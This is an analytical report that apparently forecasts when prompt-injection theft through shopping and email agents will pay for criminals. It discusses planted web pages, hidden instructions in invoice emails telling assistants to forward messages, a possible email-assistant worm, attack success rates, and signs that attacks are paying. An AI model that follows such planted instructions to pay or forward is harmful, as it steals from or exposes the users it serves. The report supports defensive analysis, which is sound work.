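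One such theft can repay months of failed attempts, but each theft needs its own weak system, and the next developer may leave the rule in place. A forecast date would depend on how many agents control wallets worth emptying, and nobody has published that number. The obstacle to stealing company payments is the person who approves them. Barracuda recommends having a person approve payments and changes to suppliers' bank details, and a company that followed this advice would lose money only if the attacker fooled that person too.

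### How earlier forecasts did

Security companies publish predictions every winter, and several for 2026 are nearly due. They are often hard to score because few contain a number.

The boldest forecast has failed. Palo Alto Networks' *6 Predictions for the AI Economy* said that in 2026 attackers "will no longer make humans their primary target" and will go after AI agents instead. But this year's million phishing attacks and million invoice emails all targeted people. Palo Alto Networks sells protection for AI agents, so it had a commercial reason to predict an early change.

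Google did better with a vaguer prediction. Its *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026* expected "a significant rise in targeted attacks on enterprise AI systems", according to Virtualization Review (2025). Attempts did increase, and by October criminals were hiding text for companies' email assistants. But "significant" could describe almost any rise. In May, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) still reported only a handful of confirmed victims. Google's April prediction about planted web text gives no deadline beyond "the near future".

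In July, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* predicted that within months organisations would encounter the techniques it had found for sale. Emails with invisible text took about three months to appear. It also named calendar invitations and advertisements that carry instructions for agents, but the October reports describe neither, so that part of the forecast is still open. The forecast was based on tools that sellers were already advertising, which may explain why it did better than the general predictions. Proofpoint's *Insider risk in the age of AI* predicted that autonomous agents would become a new kind of insider threat, which could hardly fail because it requires only that an agent could misuse its access.

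Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast that an AI agent would cause a public breach that led to dismissals. The forecast covers accidents as well as attacks, so it would be weak evidence about criminals even if it came true.

Gartner (2026), a research company, predicted in April that by 2028 a quarter of companies' generative AI applications would suffer at least five minor security incidents a year. Someone could in principle check that frequency, though companies rarely publish minor incidents. In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents would exploit weak access controls and prompt injection. Gartner's *Virtual Briefing* instead says that over half of attacks will involve access control and that prompt injection will be a main way in. Both versions predict a share of attacks, which could be six out of ten or six million out of ten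 million. A forecast of the number of attacks would be more useful for deciding how much to spend on defence. Gartner forecasts that spending on all AI security will be 4.8 billion dollars in 2027. That is more than 100 times the roughly 39 million dollars that thieves could take from shoppers' agents at present, although most of the money will protect companies against other things.

Forecasting questions have to define what counts, which is difficult. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, *Computer-use AI agent gets scammed / falls victim to a phishing attack* asked whether this would happen in 2025. Users disagreed about whether clicking a bad link was enough, or whether the agent had to lose money or give away a password. One suggested counting whatever a reliable news outlet called a scam. Guardio's agent did buy a watch from a fake shop that year, but Guardio had built the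 shop, so the answer also depends on whether a staged scam counts.

Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* stood at 21% in April, when few people had bet on it. It covers companies worth over $10 billion and agents that their own staff had switched on, and its example is an agent that deletes a database by mistake. A shopper could learn little from either question about the risk of theft.

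At ICLR 2025, a large AI research conference, Matthew Jagielski asked colleagues what form harm from prompt injection would take. His *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* reports that five named widespread influence and three named financial harm, through web agents or automated trading. The sample is tiny, and some people gave more than one answer, but the order looks right so far, since sellers who influence recommendations reach far more people than thieves do.

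### Three ways to set a date

The break-even calculation, the adoption lags of earlier crimes and the growth in planted pages give different dates, partly because they measure different things.

For recommendation manipulation, the calculation and the historical precedent agree. By the calculation, it is profitable now. Search-engine spam, the closest precedent, took four years at most, and Greshake and colleagues described recommendation manipulation almost four years ago. The count of planted pages is little help because it misses flattering text that contains no instructions.

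A newcomer to theft through shoppers' agents would start to cover costs between 2028 and 2030. Earlier criminals took one to four more years to make an attack routine once the last thing they needed had arrived, which suggests a date between 2029 and 2034. The median lag of eight years points to 2031 if we count from Greshake and colleagues' 2023 paper, or 2033 if we count from the first tests of agents that could buy things, in 2025. The two methods share some judgements about the same history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

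Google found that malicious pages rose 32% in three months. If they kept growing at that rate, they would be 85 times as common four years after February 2026. The starting number is unpublished, but if it was 33 pages that month, there would be about 2,800 by February 2030, or one in every 900,000 pages of an archive the size of Google's. If it was 330, malicious pages would make up one in 90,000.

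At the assumed growth rate, agents that can make payments would make about a billion page visits a week by early 2030. If they chose pages at random, they would encounter malicious text between 1,100 and 11,000 times a week, and at a 1% success rate it would mislead between 11 and 110 agents a week worldwide. Criminals would do better by pushing their pages up the search results. Still, a trend that looks alarming as a percentage could continue for four years and produce few victims.

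The methods' forecasts differ most over the next three years. If the trend is right, theft should already be growing, from a very low level. The calculation suggests that some criminals could start making money in 2028, while the historical lags put the chance of routine theft before 2030 at about one in six. The calculation deserves most weight on which attacks will come first, because it compares them directly. The lags are better for estimating dates, because they include delays that the calculation leaves out. Allowing for today's cheaper tools and easier payment, the chance that theft through shoppers' agents becomes routine before 2030 is perhaps one in five.

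### A long delay or a sudden rise

Better models could delay theft by many years. The dates for small payments assume that planted text works as often in 2030 as it does now, while the number of agents grows 2.7-fold a year. If the success rate halved every year, successful attacks would grow 1.35-fold a year. The 2028 date would move to 2031, and the 2030 date to about 2038. If the success rate fell more than 2.7-fold a year, the attack would never cover its rent on the same share of visits.

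Anthropic's best models have improved faster than that. The success rate of attacks in the browser test fell more than eightfold between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. But the success rate against the weakest agent that many people allow to make payments matters most to criminals.

Spending caps delay large thefts more than small ones. A 50-dollar cap stops a 2,000-dollar theft but not a 3-dollar charge. Caps therefore push thieves towards small payments, where disputes are the better defence. A bank that let customers dispute a small agent payment with one tap might do more than a cap, since small thefts fail once one victim in six complains.

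Quick fixes also delay newcomers who rent their tools. If the agent's provider blocks the attack text after two weeks and the tool's seller has no replacement, a newcomer needs about 10,000 visits a month instead of 5,000.

A change in how agents pay could cause a sudden rise. Suppose the main companies stopped asking for approval of payments under 10 dollars, to make shopping quicker. The number of agents that would complete a misled payment would jump from 195,000 to 2 million, which is more than two years of growth at the assumed pace. A criminal who receives one visit in 100,000 would then cover the rent at a success rate of 2.9% instead of 30%. That is just below the 3.1% success rate for a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the attack would go from clearly unprofitable to roughly breaking even.

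A good, cheap attack kit would matter much more after such a change, just as Mirai's code mattered more to operators who already had paying customers.

In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026) fears a faster attack, one that spreads through the AI systems that read people's email. Criminals or a government would collect lists of addresses in advance and launch it once freely available models had caught up with GPT-6 or Fable 5, which he expected between late 2026 and early 2027. A worm would not be short of visits, because every misled assistant would send the text on to new ones. October's invoice emails contained hidden instructions to forward a message, which is the main thing a worm would need an assistant to do.

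There was no obvious way to make money from phone worms, but Miessler's worm could steal company data, which can be sold. Companies can stop it quite simply, though, by requiring approval before an assistant emails a new address. A worm remains possible, but that is no reason to expect routine theft soon.

### Signs that an attack has begun to pay

Most of the inputs will change before the thefts do, and anyone can follow several of them in public.

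| Sign | Latest reading | What would suggest that attacks pay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that would complete a misled small payment | About 195,000, a guess | More than 700,000, or a large company that stops asking before small payments |
| Cryptocurrency wallets named on planted pages | One received money, but not the sum the page requested | Many payments of exactly the requested sum |
| Injection tools for sale | From 150 dollars a month, still experimental | Sellers who ask for a share of the takings instead of rent |
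| Injections in email | In June, almost all aimed at security filters | Most aimed at assistants that can pay or forward |
| Malicious planted pages | Up 32% in three months, from an unpublished number | A published count that keeps tripling, across many separate owners |
| Single-attempt success on widely used models | 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol | No fall for a year while agents multiply |
| Disputed payments that agents made | No published figure | A higher rate than for ordinary card payments |

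Planted pages and tools are the easiest signs to count, but they are also easy to misread as proof that an attack makes money, because newcomers may take up an attack that earns them nothing. A seller who wants a share of the takings is better evidence, because that seller loses money if the tool doesn't work. Payments to wallets are better still, since a steady run of 3-dollar payments to the same address would be hard to explain unless the attack was making money.
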